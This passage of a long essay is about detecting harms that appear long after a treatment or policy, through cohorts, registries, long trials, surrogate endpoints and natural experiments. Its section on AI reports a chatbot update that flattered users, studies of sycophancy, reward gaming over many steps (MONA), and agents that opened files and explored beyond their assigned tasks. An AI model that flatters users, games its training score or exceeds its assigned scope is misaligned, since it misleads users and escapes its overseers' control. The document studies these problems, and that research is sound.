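The figures for 2022 and 2025 come from the FDA (2025), and the 2024 report appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *CRISPR-Cas editing technologies for viral-mediated gene therapies of human diseases* gives six cases for the same group because the seventh boy had leukaemia and the paper counts only myelodysplastic cancers, in which the bone marrow makes defective blood cells.

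The number of boys stayed at 67, so the rise reflects longer observation. When the FDA (2024) announced an investigation that November, doctors had diagnosed the cancers between 14 and 92 months after treatment. Eight months later, the longest interval between treatment and diagnosis was ten years. A one-year trial of the same 67 boys would have found no cases, and by the rule of three its investigators could have put the risk below about 4.5 per cent. Because the group is small, the true risk so far could be anywhere from about 8 to 25 per cent, and more cases may follow.

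The excess was clear without a careful calculation of expected cases. Cancers of this kind occur in roughly one child in 100,000 a year, so even with ten years of follow-up for every boy, the expected number would be below 0.01. Researchers also found physical evidence of the cause. Patients who developed cancer had multiplying cells with the vector inserted in *MECOM* and *PRDM16*, two genes known to promote cancer. Skysona's vector contains an unusually strong genetic switch, which probably contributed. The chemotherapy that patients receive to make room in the bone marrow may also have contributed.

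According to *Gene and Cellular Therapies for Leukodystrophies*, preclinical work did not identify insertion near cancer genes as a measurable hazard. The general risk was well known, but the long follow-up showed how large it was.

In August 2025 the FDA restricted Skysona to boys with no suitably matched stem-cell donor. By then nine of the ten boys with cancer had received a donor transplant to treat it, and one had died of causes related to that treatment. Some had developed cancer before Skysona had time to help them. The agency advises blood counts at least every three months and monitoring for life.

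### T-cell cancers after CAR-T treatment

In CAR-T treatment, doctors take T cells, a type of immune cell, from a patient with blood cancer, add a gene that makes the cells attack the cancer, and return them to the patient. The vector that carries the gene inserts itself into the cells' DNA, so the treated cells could in principle become cancerous.

In November 2023 the FDA announced reports of T-cell cancers in patients treated with CAR-T therapies, some of them from its reporting database, FAERS. It began changing the labels of all six approved products in January 2024 and required a boxed warning that April. The cancers could appear within weeks of the infusion, and some patients died, according to the FDA (2024). There were 28 American reports at the time, three with evidence of likely CAR-T involvement, according to The Hospitalist.

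European regulators examined 38 suspected cases of T-cell cancer among about 42,500 patients treated with CAR T-cell therapy worldwide by April 2024, or roughly one in 1,000. Whether that is more than expected depends on how many person-years the patients were followed. *Secondary malignancy of T-cell origin after CAR T-cell therapy*, which describes the European review, notes that people with the blood cancers in question already have almost five times the usual risk of a T-cell cancer. That is an excess of about 18 cases per 100,000 person-years, which implies a total background rate of about 22.5. The table shows what the 38 cases would mean at different lengths of follow-up.

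| Average follow-up | Person-years | Expected cases | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 42,500 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 2 years | 85,000 | 19 | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 170,000 | 38 | 1.0 |

So the same 38 cases could be a fourfold increase or no increase. Doctors also fail to report some cases, which would make the true ratio higher. The best evidence that CAR-T treatment can cause these cancers comes from tumours that contain the added gene. *The risk and management strategies for second primary tumor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tumours have been found only rarely. A tumour without the gene suggests another cause, such as earlier chemotherapy.

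Ordinary cohorts were too small to settle whether CAR T-cell therapy causes T-cell cancers. *Late Adverse Events After Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy* reports no T-cell cancers among about 170 patients followed for a median of 13.9 months. A risk of one in 1,000 would usually produce no cases in a group that size, even with perfect follow-up.

The label change concerned the rarer kind of blood cancer. Most new blood cancers after CAR-T treatment begin in other bone-marrow cells, and estimates of how often they occur vary widely. *Clonal Hematopoiesis and CAR T Cell Therapy* cites one hospital where about 11 per cent of 159 lymphoma patients developed such a cancer within two years, and a study of 355 patients at two hospitals in which about 4 per cent developed any new blood cancer within three years. Chemotherapy is also known to cause these cancers years later, and most of the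 patients had already received it, so it is hard to tell how many cases are due to CAR-T.

Regulators have since made the treatment easier to use. In June 2025 the FDA ended the special safety programme for CAR-T products but kept the requirement that manufacturers follow patients for 15 years. In November 2026 it removed a restriction that had excluded lymphoma of the brain and spinal cord from the approved uses of one product, Breyanzi (Ryan, 2026, *FDA Removes Limitations of Use for Liso-Cel in Primary Central Nervous System*).

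These decisions are reasonable for people with aggressive blood cancers, whose one-in-1,000 risk of another cancer is small compared with their risk of dying of the first. Doctors are now also trying CAR-T for autoimmune diseases such as lupus. Many of these patients could live for decades, so the risk of a later cancer matters more in deciding whether to treat them. *Chimeric antigen receptor T-cell therapy for rheumatic diseases* concludes that too few of them have received it, and too recently, to estimate their cancer risk, and calls for long-term registries.

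No comparable 15-year rule covers pills. The FDA could use the same legal power to order a long safety study of zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, but it normally needs a reason to suspect a serious risk. With gene therapy, the leukaemias of the early 2000s gave it that reason for a whole class of products. A pill also leaves no trace in a tumour's DNA, so a study of zasocitinib would depend much more on comparing the number of cases observed with the number expected.

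### A cohort assembled after the event

Researchers can sometimes build a cohort decades after exposure began. Starting in 1951, a DuPont plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, used PFOA, an industrial chemical also called C8, to make Teflon. The chemical escaped into the air and the Ohio River and reached drinking water in West Virginia and Ohio. Residents sued, and the settlement paid for a health study and a panel of three epidemiologists whom both sides accepted.

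In 2005 and 2006, 69,030 people who had lived, worked or gone to school in six affected water districts joined the study. They answered questions about their health, and most gave blood. Each received up to $400. Their median PFOA level was about 28 nanograms per millilitre, compared with about 4 in the general US population.

A blood sample taken in 2005 is a poor measure of exposure in 1975, because the body removes half its PFOA every two to four years. After 30 years, less than 1 per cent of the original amount would remain. The researchers therefore reconstructed each person's exposure year by year. They estimated how much PFOA the plant had released and modelled how it had moved through air, river and groundwater into each water supply. They combined the results with participants' past addresses and water sources, then used how quickly the body clears PFOA to estimate the level in each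 person's blood.

To check the method, the researchers compared its estimates for 2005–06 with measured blood levels. The rank correlation was about 0.67, where 1 would mean the model ranked everyone correctly. That is good enough to separate heavily exposed people from lightly exposed ones, but not to determine each person's exact dose. The researchers could not check the estimates for the 1960s this way.

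The panel then compared people with higher and lower estimated exposure. This avoided the need for an unexposed group, which would have been hard to find because nearly all Americans have some PFOA in their blood. In 2011 and 2012, after examining more than 50 diseases, the panel found a "probable link", meaning that a connection was more likely than not, with six conditions:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
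- thyroid disease
- ulcerative colitis
- high cholesterol
- high blood pressure in pregnancy, including pre-eclampsia

Some of these findings rest on few cases; only 17 of the about 32,000 adults in the main cancer analysis had developed testicular cancer. The design also missed anyone who had died of a PFOA-related disease before enrolment began, so the data on the deadliest harms are probably incomplete. Still, the study connected common diseases to a chemical that people had unknowingly been drinking, which a doctor watching for unusual cases could hardly have done.

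The C8 study succeeded because researchers could combine DuPont's production history, old addresses and the blood samples. Researchers could study AI-designed drugs in a similar way if prescription and design records survived, even if nobody had planned the study beforehand.

### Linked health records

Insurance claims and hospital files already contain much of the information needed for a cohort. The FDA's Sentinel system, which began with a 2007 act of Congress and became fully operational in 2016, searches such records covering tens of millions of Americans. The insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same computer program, and they return summary results.

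Sentinel can correct a misleading picture from voluntary reports. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, doctors reported so many cases of bleeding that it looked more dangerous than warfarin, the older alternative. The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of each drug and found no higher rate of bleeding with dabigatran. A later, more careful study of older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, found a difference that the quicker Sentinel analysis had missed. Patients on dabigatran had fewer brain haemorrhages but more bleeding in the stomach and gut.

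Sentinel is well suited to detecting bleeding, which happens soon after treatment, but much less suited to detecting late harms, because Americans often change insurer when they change jobs. If 15 per cent of an insurer's members leave each year, 0.85¹⁵, or about 9 per cent, will remain after 15 years. Of 100,000 people who started the invented pill in one year, 100 would eventually fall ill, but the insurer that had paid for the pill would see about nine of them.

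The other 91 would still appear in the data, but their new insurers would record the tumours without knowing that these people had taken the pill. An analyst could then count them as unexposed cases, which would raise the apparent background rate and make the pill look safer than it is.

Linking records across insurers would let researchers follow many of the people who change insurers, but the United States has no health identification number that follows every patient for life. Older people are easier to follow because most stay in Medicare until they die. State cancer registries and national death records can also show what happened to people after they left an insurer, if researchers can match the names and have permission to do so.

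Long-term follow-up is easier in the Nordic countries. Denmark has given every resident a personal number since 1968, and it has registered cancers since 1943 and prescriptions since the mid-1990s. A Danish researcher can find everyone who took a drug in 1996 and see who had cancer in 2026. However, Denmark has only about six million people, so very rare harms may produce too few cases to detect, and its records can't show the effects of drugs that aren't sold there.

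### Whether anyone records exposure to AI

Sentinel and the Danish registers record who took a drug and when, but not whether AI helped design it or which system did. To follow people who took AI-designed drugs, a researcher would have to add that information from a separate list. It can be hard to decide which drugs belong on that list, as the Chinese COVID-19 pill shows.

People also encounter AI directly, and most current proposals for recording exposure concern this kind of contact. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from air pollution research. *Personal* exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. *Ambient* exposure comes from AI that other people or institutions use, such as software that sets the order in which an emergency department sees patients. Someone who has never used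 a chatbot can still have considerable exposure to AI.

Surveys can roughly measure personal exposure to AI. Parikh and colleagues analysed a nationally representative survey of 1,163 American adults, in which 57 per cent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose and 17 per cent used AI for health. The survey did not cover what happened to them afterwards. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes and no established cohort that does so over time, so their framework remains a research plan.

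One proposed study would follow teenagers without depression for a year and compare heavy chatbot users with the rest. It would face two difficulties that drug studies mostly don't have. A company may change the chatbot partway through the year, so daily use in December may not be the same exposure as daily use in January. Teenagers who are becoming depressed may also turn to chatbots for support, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they were not.

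Ambient exposure is harder to study because there may be no unexposed people left for comparison. Parikh and colleagues suggest comparing people's health before and after a company changes its safety filters or a government passes a new rule. Policies drafted with AI can also be treated as ambient exposure, since they affect everyone subject to them. Researchers could identify those people from dates and places of residence alone, but only if the government disclosed how it had used AI.

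*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard for creating a record each time a medical AI model runs. The record has nine fields, including the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs and outputs, and what happened afterwards. Hospitals can add the outcome later, which is essential for detecting delayed harm.

| Pilot | AI system | Length | Patients | Records |
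|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of organ failure in intensive care | 114 days | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts worsening tetanus | 289 days | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extracts data for reports on sepsis care | 89 days | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 days | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The pilots found faults. In Bern, the average predicted risk for patients who were about to deteriorate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last laboratory test increased. The model had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign that nobody was worried. Its developers had checked for this problem before release but found only a minor effect, because they had left out the periods with missing measurements. A doctor would have seen a reassuring score with no way to know why it was low.

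None of the pilots lasted a year, so they could not show whether MedLog would help to find a harm that takes 15 years to appear. Noori and colleagues also let hospitals keep detailed records for a shorter time than summaries. This is a sensible way to limit storage costs, but someone investigating a late harm might need the details. MedLog also starts when a model is used in health care, so it would not record the design of zasocitinib, which took place years before any patient received the pill.

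Other proposals have less evidence behind them so far. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes reducing each exchange between a professional and an AI system to eight standard fields, including how well the AI's advice fits official policy and the evidence. A language model would do the scoring. In a small trial on 19 published, fictional patient cases, the scores for policy and evidence matched in more than 80 per cent of cases when the model repeated the task. This shows that the scoring is fairly consistent, but Tempest-Walters leaves it to later studies to test whether a low score predicts harm to a patient.

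Jiang and Colditz have run cohort studies of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. They gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks and recorded when an agent opened files it did not need. Agents that had done so earlier in a task had about twice the odds of later exploring parts of the computer outside their assignment (range 1.08 to 3.55). The method could help developers find warning signs in the behaviour of AI systems, but it does not measure harm to people, and the study followed each agent for only 18 tasks.

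Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose but have not tested monitoring that takes account of users' ages, because a harm such as dependence on a chatbot may build up over months and affect a teenager differently from an adult. They also cite a finding that only 9 per cent of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. For the other 91 per cent, a researcher who later wanted to build a cohort would depend on hospitals having kept suitable records for some other reason.

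## Long randomised trials and short-term substitutes for them

A persistent weakness of cohort studies is that people who take a drug differ from people who don't. Users of a new pill may be heavier, richer or already ill, and over 15 years such differences can produce a gap in disease rates unrelated to the pill. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the product at random, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The comparison remains fair for decades if researchers keep track of everyone.

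Random assignment is most useful when the harm is common. Suppose that 10 per cent of people develop heart disease within 20 years and a pill raises this to 12 per cent. Diet could explain the difference in a cohort study. In a randomised trial with 5,000 people in each group, there would be about 600 cases among those given the pill and 500 in the comparison group, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 trials. The comparison group also provides the background rate, so the researchers would not need one from elsewhere.

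Drug trials before approval are usually too short to use this advantage. Two trials of social policy have followed people for much longer.

### Mentoring in Cambridge and Somerville

In 1935 Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, founded a study of whether a steady adult friend could keep boys out of crime. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. Staff chose 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. They matched the boys into 325 pairs on 142 characteristics and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. From 1939 to 1945, paid counsellors visited the boys selected for help about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their parents. The other boys received no special services.

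Reviews in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the late 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men, who were by then about 47. Two-thirds of the helped men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had done them good, but Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, reports that the records did not support them:

| Outcome | Helped | Not helped |
|---|---|---|
| At least two crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% |
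| Died by the time of the follow-up | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| White-collar or professional job, among men who replied | 29% | 43% |

The same number of men in each group had a conviction. Among the men who had died, those who had been helped died six years younger on average than those who had not. The helped men also reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness.

McCord suggested several explanations. The counsellors' values may have clashed with those of the boys' families, or the boys may have come to depend on help that then stopped. The programme may also have given the boys hopes that were not met later in life, or led them to see themselves as people who needed help. When she tested these explanations against her questionnaires, she found some support only for the one about unmet hopes.

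McCord later worked with the psychologist Thomas Dishion on another explanation, that boys at summer camp had rewarded one another for boasting about bad behaviour. Boys whom the programme sent to camp more than once did far worse than their matched partners, by a ratio of about ten to one, while a single stay made no difference. But the programme did not choose the campers at random, and the boys who went back may already have been more likely to get into trouble. McCord and her colleagues acknowledged this problem, as Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cohort Profile*.

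The evidence of harm is weaker than the study's fame suggests. In 1942 the project cut its sample to 253 pairs. Welsh and colleagues attribute the cut to wartime shortages, but according to Gottfredson, the staff dropped pairs in which the helped boy had few needs. That would have removed some likely successes from the treated group, while the control group lost a more ordinary mix of boys. The remaining controls had a slight advantage on 19 of 20 background measures. If the measures had been independent, an imbalance that large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 25,000 times. They overlapped, so the imbalance is less remarkable than that.

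McCord also compared the groups on many outcomes, and most showed no difference. Fewer than half of the men in each group returned her questionnaire. The crime result covers only men with a criminal record, a subgroup that was not chosen at random. Police and court records for all 325 original pairs, which the 1942 cut could not distort, had shown that the helped boys did only slightly worse. The trial is good evidence that the mentoring did not reduce crime, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

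Welsh and colleagues followed up the study when the youngest men were in their eighties and found that 446 of the 506 had died. The median age at death was 69 in the helped group and 70 in the control group. At any given age, helped men died at 1.18 times the rate of the others, with a range of 0.98 to 1.41. Welsh and colleagues concluded that the earlier effect on deaths had not persisted, though the range is also compatible with a modest harm. They did not examine crime in old age.

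### Pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

Tennessee offers a free year of school to four-year-olds from poor families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places and used a lottery, which created a randomised trial of 2,990 children. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed the children through state school records until sixth grade, when they were about 12.

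At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who had attended were clearly ahead, especially in early literacy. Most of the lead had disappeared by the end of kindergarten. By third grade these children were behind, and by sixth grade they were further behind. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which allow comparison between tests.

| Subject | Third grade, all children offered a place | Sixth grade, all children offered a place | Sixth grade, estimate for those who attended |
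|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Mathematics | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Science | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.25 |

A loss of 0.33 standard deviations would move a child from the middle of the class to about the 37th percentile. By sixth grade, 27.3 per cent of the children offered a place had broken a school rule or committed a more serious offence, compared with 23.4 per cent of the others. The children offered a place were also more likely to be in special education (11.7 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent).

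The last column is larger because the lottery did not fully determine who attended. About 87 per cent of the lottery's winners went to pre-kindergarten, but so did 34 per cent of its losers, who found a place some other way. The offer therefore raised attendance by only 53 percentage points. If the offer affected children only by getting them to attend, the effect of attending is the effect of the offer divided by 0.53, or nearly twice as large. Comparing attenders with non-attenders would have lost the benefit of random assignment, since parents who find another place may differ from those who don't.

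Durkin and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the reversal. Pre-kindergarten teaches skills with a ceiling, such as the 26 letters, which other children soon learn in kindergarten. It may do less for vocabulary, reasoning and attention, which matter more in later grades. That could explain why the lead disappeared, but not why it became a deficit. One possible reason for the deficit is that adults have to tightly control a room of 20 four-year-olds, which may keep the children from learning to control themselves. Another is that an extra year in school gave staff more time to place children in special education, where they tended to stay. The trial did not test any of these explanations directly.

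The study has weaknesses, but none easily explains the result. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance. They lost one year of scores for each group of children when the state's testing system failed. When they filled in missing data with estimates, the effects on special education and serious offences shrank and could have been due to chance, but the test-score losses hardly changed. The early gains come from a smaller group of 1,076 children whose parents consented to extra tests, and in the first year only 24 per cent of parents did. That group also showed losses in sixth grade. Durkin and colleagues later corrected a coding error, but it affected only supplementary tables.

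A poor programme is an unlikely explanation for Tennessee's later results, although some critics suspected it. The programme met nine of the ten quality standards that a national research institute then recommended, and its immediate results matched or beat those of other states. It could still have been poor if the standards and the early tests both missed what matters.

Sixth-grade scores are not the final outcome either. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2021) followed into adulthood more than 4,000 children who had entered pre-school lotteries from 1997 to 2003. It found no detectable effect on school test scores, but children who attended were more likely to go to college. The Tennessee children are now young adults, and their losses could shrink, grow or turn out to matter little.

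### Rofecoxib and the 18-month dispute

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was a painkiller designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. An early warning came from VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. According to CMAJ, the published report listed 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib, whose risk was 4.25 times that of patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. A company memo later showed that at least two of the report's authors had known of three more heart attacks, which would have raised the ratio to 5.0. Merck replied that the three had occurred after the trial's cut-off date. Naproxen may also have protected the heart, and because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show how much of the difference was due to each drug.

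The APPROVe trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 patients to test whether three years of the drug would prevent growths in the bowel. The trial stopped early in September 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew the drug. The figures come from *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) and count events caused by blood clots, mostly heart attacks and strokes.

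| Period | Events on rofecoxib | Events on placebo | Relative risk (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 20 | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 6 | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 | 26 | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the extra risk became apparent after 18 months. NHPR's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006) reported that Merck, facing thousands of lawsuits, used this finding in court to argue that short-term use of Vioxx had been safe.

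The table does not establish a delay. In the first 18 months, the plausible range for the relative risk runs up to 2.15, so the drug could have nearly doubled the risk from the first day. The later jump in relative risk also comes more from the placebo group than from the rofecoxib group. Between the two periods, the rate of events rose from 1.33 to 1.71 per 100 person-years on rofecoxib, but fell from 1.13 to 0.38 on placebo. There is no reason to expect ageing patients on placebo to become two-thirds less likely to have a heart attack or stroke. That group had only six events in the later period, so chance probably played a large part in the fall.

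The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, issued a correction in 2006. HealthDay reported that the researchers had planned to test for a change in risk using the logarithm of time but had used time itself. The journal removed the statement that event rates were similar in the first 18 months. Its statistical consultant wrote that one could not conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe, according to Physician's First Watch (2006). Merck stood by its position.

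The original analysis had also ignored events more than two weeks after a patient stopped treatment. More patients had stopped rofecoxib than placebo (32 per cent against 25 per cent), often because of high blood pressure, so the remaining patients no longer quite matched the original randomised groups. When the researchers added the missing events, the two groups seemed to diverge from about the fourth month, though the numbers were too small to be sure.

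The final report, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), put the relative risk at 1.79 and found that it did not change substantially over time. According to MDedge, its lead author, John Baron, said the numbers were too small for detailed conclusions about when the risk began, but were consistent with an early rise that lasted about a year after treatment. That is probably the best reading of the evidence. The harm seems to have started early, but it took years to collect enough cases to detect it.

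Researchers disagree about how early Merck could have known about rofecoxib's risks. Ross and colleagues pooled 30 of the company's trials and found that by December 2000 patients on the drug already had 2.18 times the rate of deaths and clotting events, according to HealthDay. That figure was imprecise enough that chance could explain it. Merck called the methods flawed, and all the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing the company, according to MDedge.

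Routine medical records showed a weaker signal. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a British study published in 2026, found an 18 per cent higher risk in current users than in past users. A year-by-year reconstruction showed that the link would not have become statistically significant until the drug's third year on sale.

### When a substitute points the wrong way

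Because long trials are slow, researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. This works for many blood-pressure drugs, but even when a measure predicts an outcome, a treatment that changes the measure may not change the outcome as expected.

The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the United States in 1987. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would save lives.

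The CAST researchers first gave patients a drug and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to an active drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had suppressed extra beats, the surrogate, in every patient assigned.

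Extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them does not repair the damage. The drugs also slow the electrical signals in heart muscle, which can trigger a fatal rhythm where the muscle is scarred or short of blood. The surrogate measured only the drugs' intended effect, not this fatal one. Without a placebo group, doctors could have attributed these deaths to the patients' heart disease.

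### The surrogate index

One measure can easily miss an important effect, so economists have tried to combine several. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang set out the method in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). It needs two sets of data. One is a new experiment with short-term results only. The other is a set of older records, from people who need not have received the treatment, with both short-term and long-term results. The method has three steps:

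1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome *Y* from the short-term measures *S* and background facts *X*, such as age. Call the prediction *h*(*S*, *X*).
2. Calculate *h*(*S*, *X*) for each person in the experiment. This number is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's average.

In symbols,

*h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

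estimated long-term effect = average *h* among the treated − average *h* among the controls,

where E means the average value in the older records.

Besides random assignment in the experiment, the answer is right only if two assumptions hold. *Surrogacy* means the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. If two people have the same *S* and *X*, knowing which one had the treatment should not help predict *Y*. *Comparability* means the short-term measures predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the older records and in the experiment. Surrogacy failed in CAST, because among patients with equally few extra heartbeats, those whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug were more likely to die.

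Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years using employment in the first 18 months. The standard error would also have been 35 per cent smaller than with the full nine years of data, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's later careers. This test was fairly easy because early employment naturally predicts later employment, and the first 18 months were themselves part of the nine-year average.

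An earlier study of the same programme shows how short-term results can mislead. *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2006) compared moving people quickly into jobs with teaching them skills first. Quick job placement did better in the short term, but skills training did relatively better in the long term, so an official who chose between them after a year would probably have made the wrong choice.

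Later checks of the index have given mixed results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Vickie Zhang, Michael Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix, using results at 63 days as the long-term benchmark. Conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95 per cent of the time. But the index would have missed between a fifth and a third of the changes that looked clearly beneficial after 63 days, depending on how the researchers applied it. *Estimating Long-Term Treatment Effects Without Long-Term Outcome Data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) used nine long trials in poorer countries and found that the index tended to give estimates that were too low. Neither check included a harm that took 15 years to appear.

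The trial of Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme shows how the index could get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the programme raised scores at the start of kindergarten by 0.3 standard deviations, and that in older records, children who scored one standard deviation higher at that age went on to score 0.5 standard deviations higher in sixth-grade mathematics. The index would predict a sixth-grade gain of 0.15 standard deviations. The trial found a loss of about 0.33 standard deviations among the children who attended.

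Surrogacy would fail here if pre-kindergarten also affected self-control, which the early tests did not measure. It would also fail if the same score meant different things in different children. A four-year-old who learned the alphabet at home may have parents who read to her every night and will keep doing so. Another child may know the same letters because a teacher drilled them, and that advantage ends when the rest of the class catches up.

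Comparability could also fail because Tennessee replaced its state tests in 2015–16. A model built on data from older pupils would have predicted scores on the old test, which the children in the trial did not take in sixth grade.

Waiting longer would have helped, because the children's scores had already turned negative by third grade. An index that included those scores would probably have predicted the loss three years before it was measured. The problem is harder for a drug with a new target, such as rentosertib, because there are no older records showing which changes in the first year lead to harm in the fifteenth year.

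### AI systems trained on quick results

AI developers also rely on short-term measures. A company can learn within seconds whether a user liked a chatbot's answer, but it may never learn whether the advice served the user well five years later. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Long-term outcomes arrive too late to be included in the score.

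Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, applied this argument to society in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure soon, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for helping that person decide whom to vote for, because nobody can quickly score the result. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime without reducing crime. Christiano offered no data, but he expected AI to make people much better at reaching the measurable goals, until those goals shaped institutions more than the things people actually wanted. The damage would build up gradually while the official figures looked good.

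Errors in a score are not enough to produce such an outcome. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated random error, both normally distributed and equally variable. If we pick the top scorer among 1,000 candidates, its true quality will on average be half as far above the mean as its score, which is still better than a typical candidate. Choosing by score does active harm only if some ways of raising the score damage the real goal, as the CAST drugs did, and training finds them. The disagreement is largely about how often that happens and whether people would notice in time.

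In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small randomised comparison liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

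This case supports Christiano's worry about the measure, since ratings and a randomised test both wrongly favoured the flattering update. It also supports the reply that companies can correct such mistakes. But flattery is easy to see in a single conversation. If the update had made people slightly worse at judging their own decisions over several years, nobody would have had a reason to withdraw it that week.

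*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tension between what people like and what may be good for them. In the experiment, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. The study measured people's intentions, so it does not show how their relationships turned out.

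Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to account for later consequences by having evaluators rate a chatbot's advice after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether a recommended product had the feature the customer needed. Models trained this way helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate ratings. The improvement depends on the simulation including the relevant harm, and a simulation could hardly include a side effect that nobody has discovered.

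Training on long-term results would carry its own risks, because a system rewarded for a distant outcome may achieve it in ways its overseers don't understand. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) propose in *MONA* to train a system to consider only its next step, while an overseer scores how promising that step looks for the future. In their experiments, this prevented several strategies that gained reward over many steps in ways the designers had not intended. The score depends on the overseer's foresight, so it would still not reflect a slow harm that the overseer fails to predict.

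There is still little direct evidence on harms that develop slowly. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so the random assignment could not show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used the chatbot more.

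## Policies already in force: natural experiments and audits

Tennessee assigned pre-kindergarten places by lottery, but most governments introduce a policy for everybody on one date. To study such a policy, researchers look for a *natural experiment*, in which a border, a date or some other accident has separated similar people into exposed and unexposed groups. If the policy uses a formula to make decisions, researchers can also *audit* the formula by running test cases through it and checking the results.

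### Comparing changes between places

Suppose Province A introduces a new policy on school discipline and neighbouring Province B does not. The table gives invented conviction rates per 1,000 teenagers.

| | Before the policy | Five years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province A (policy) | 20 | 19 | −1 |
| Province B (no policy) | 30 | 27 | −3 |

An official who looked only at Province A would see fewer convictions and might call the policy a success. But convictions fell further in Province B. Economists subtract one change from the other, a method they call *difference in differences*:

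estimated effect = −1 − (−3) = 2.

The policy seems to have added two convictions per 1,000 teenagers.

The provinces' rates can start at different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers usually check whether the two rates moved together before the policy. If they did, this supports the assumption for the next few years, but much less strongly for the next 20.

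Small errors in this assumption grow with time. If Province A's rate would have fallen more slowly than Province B's anyway, by 0.1 per 1,000 each year, then after *t* years

estimated effect = true effect + 0.1 × *t*.

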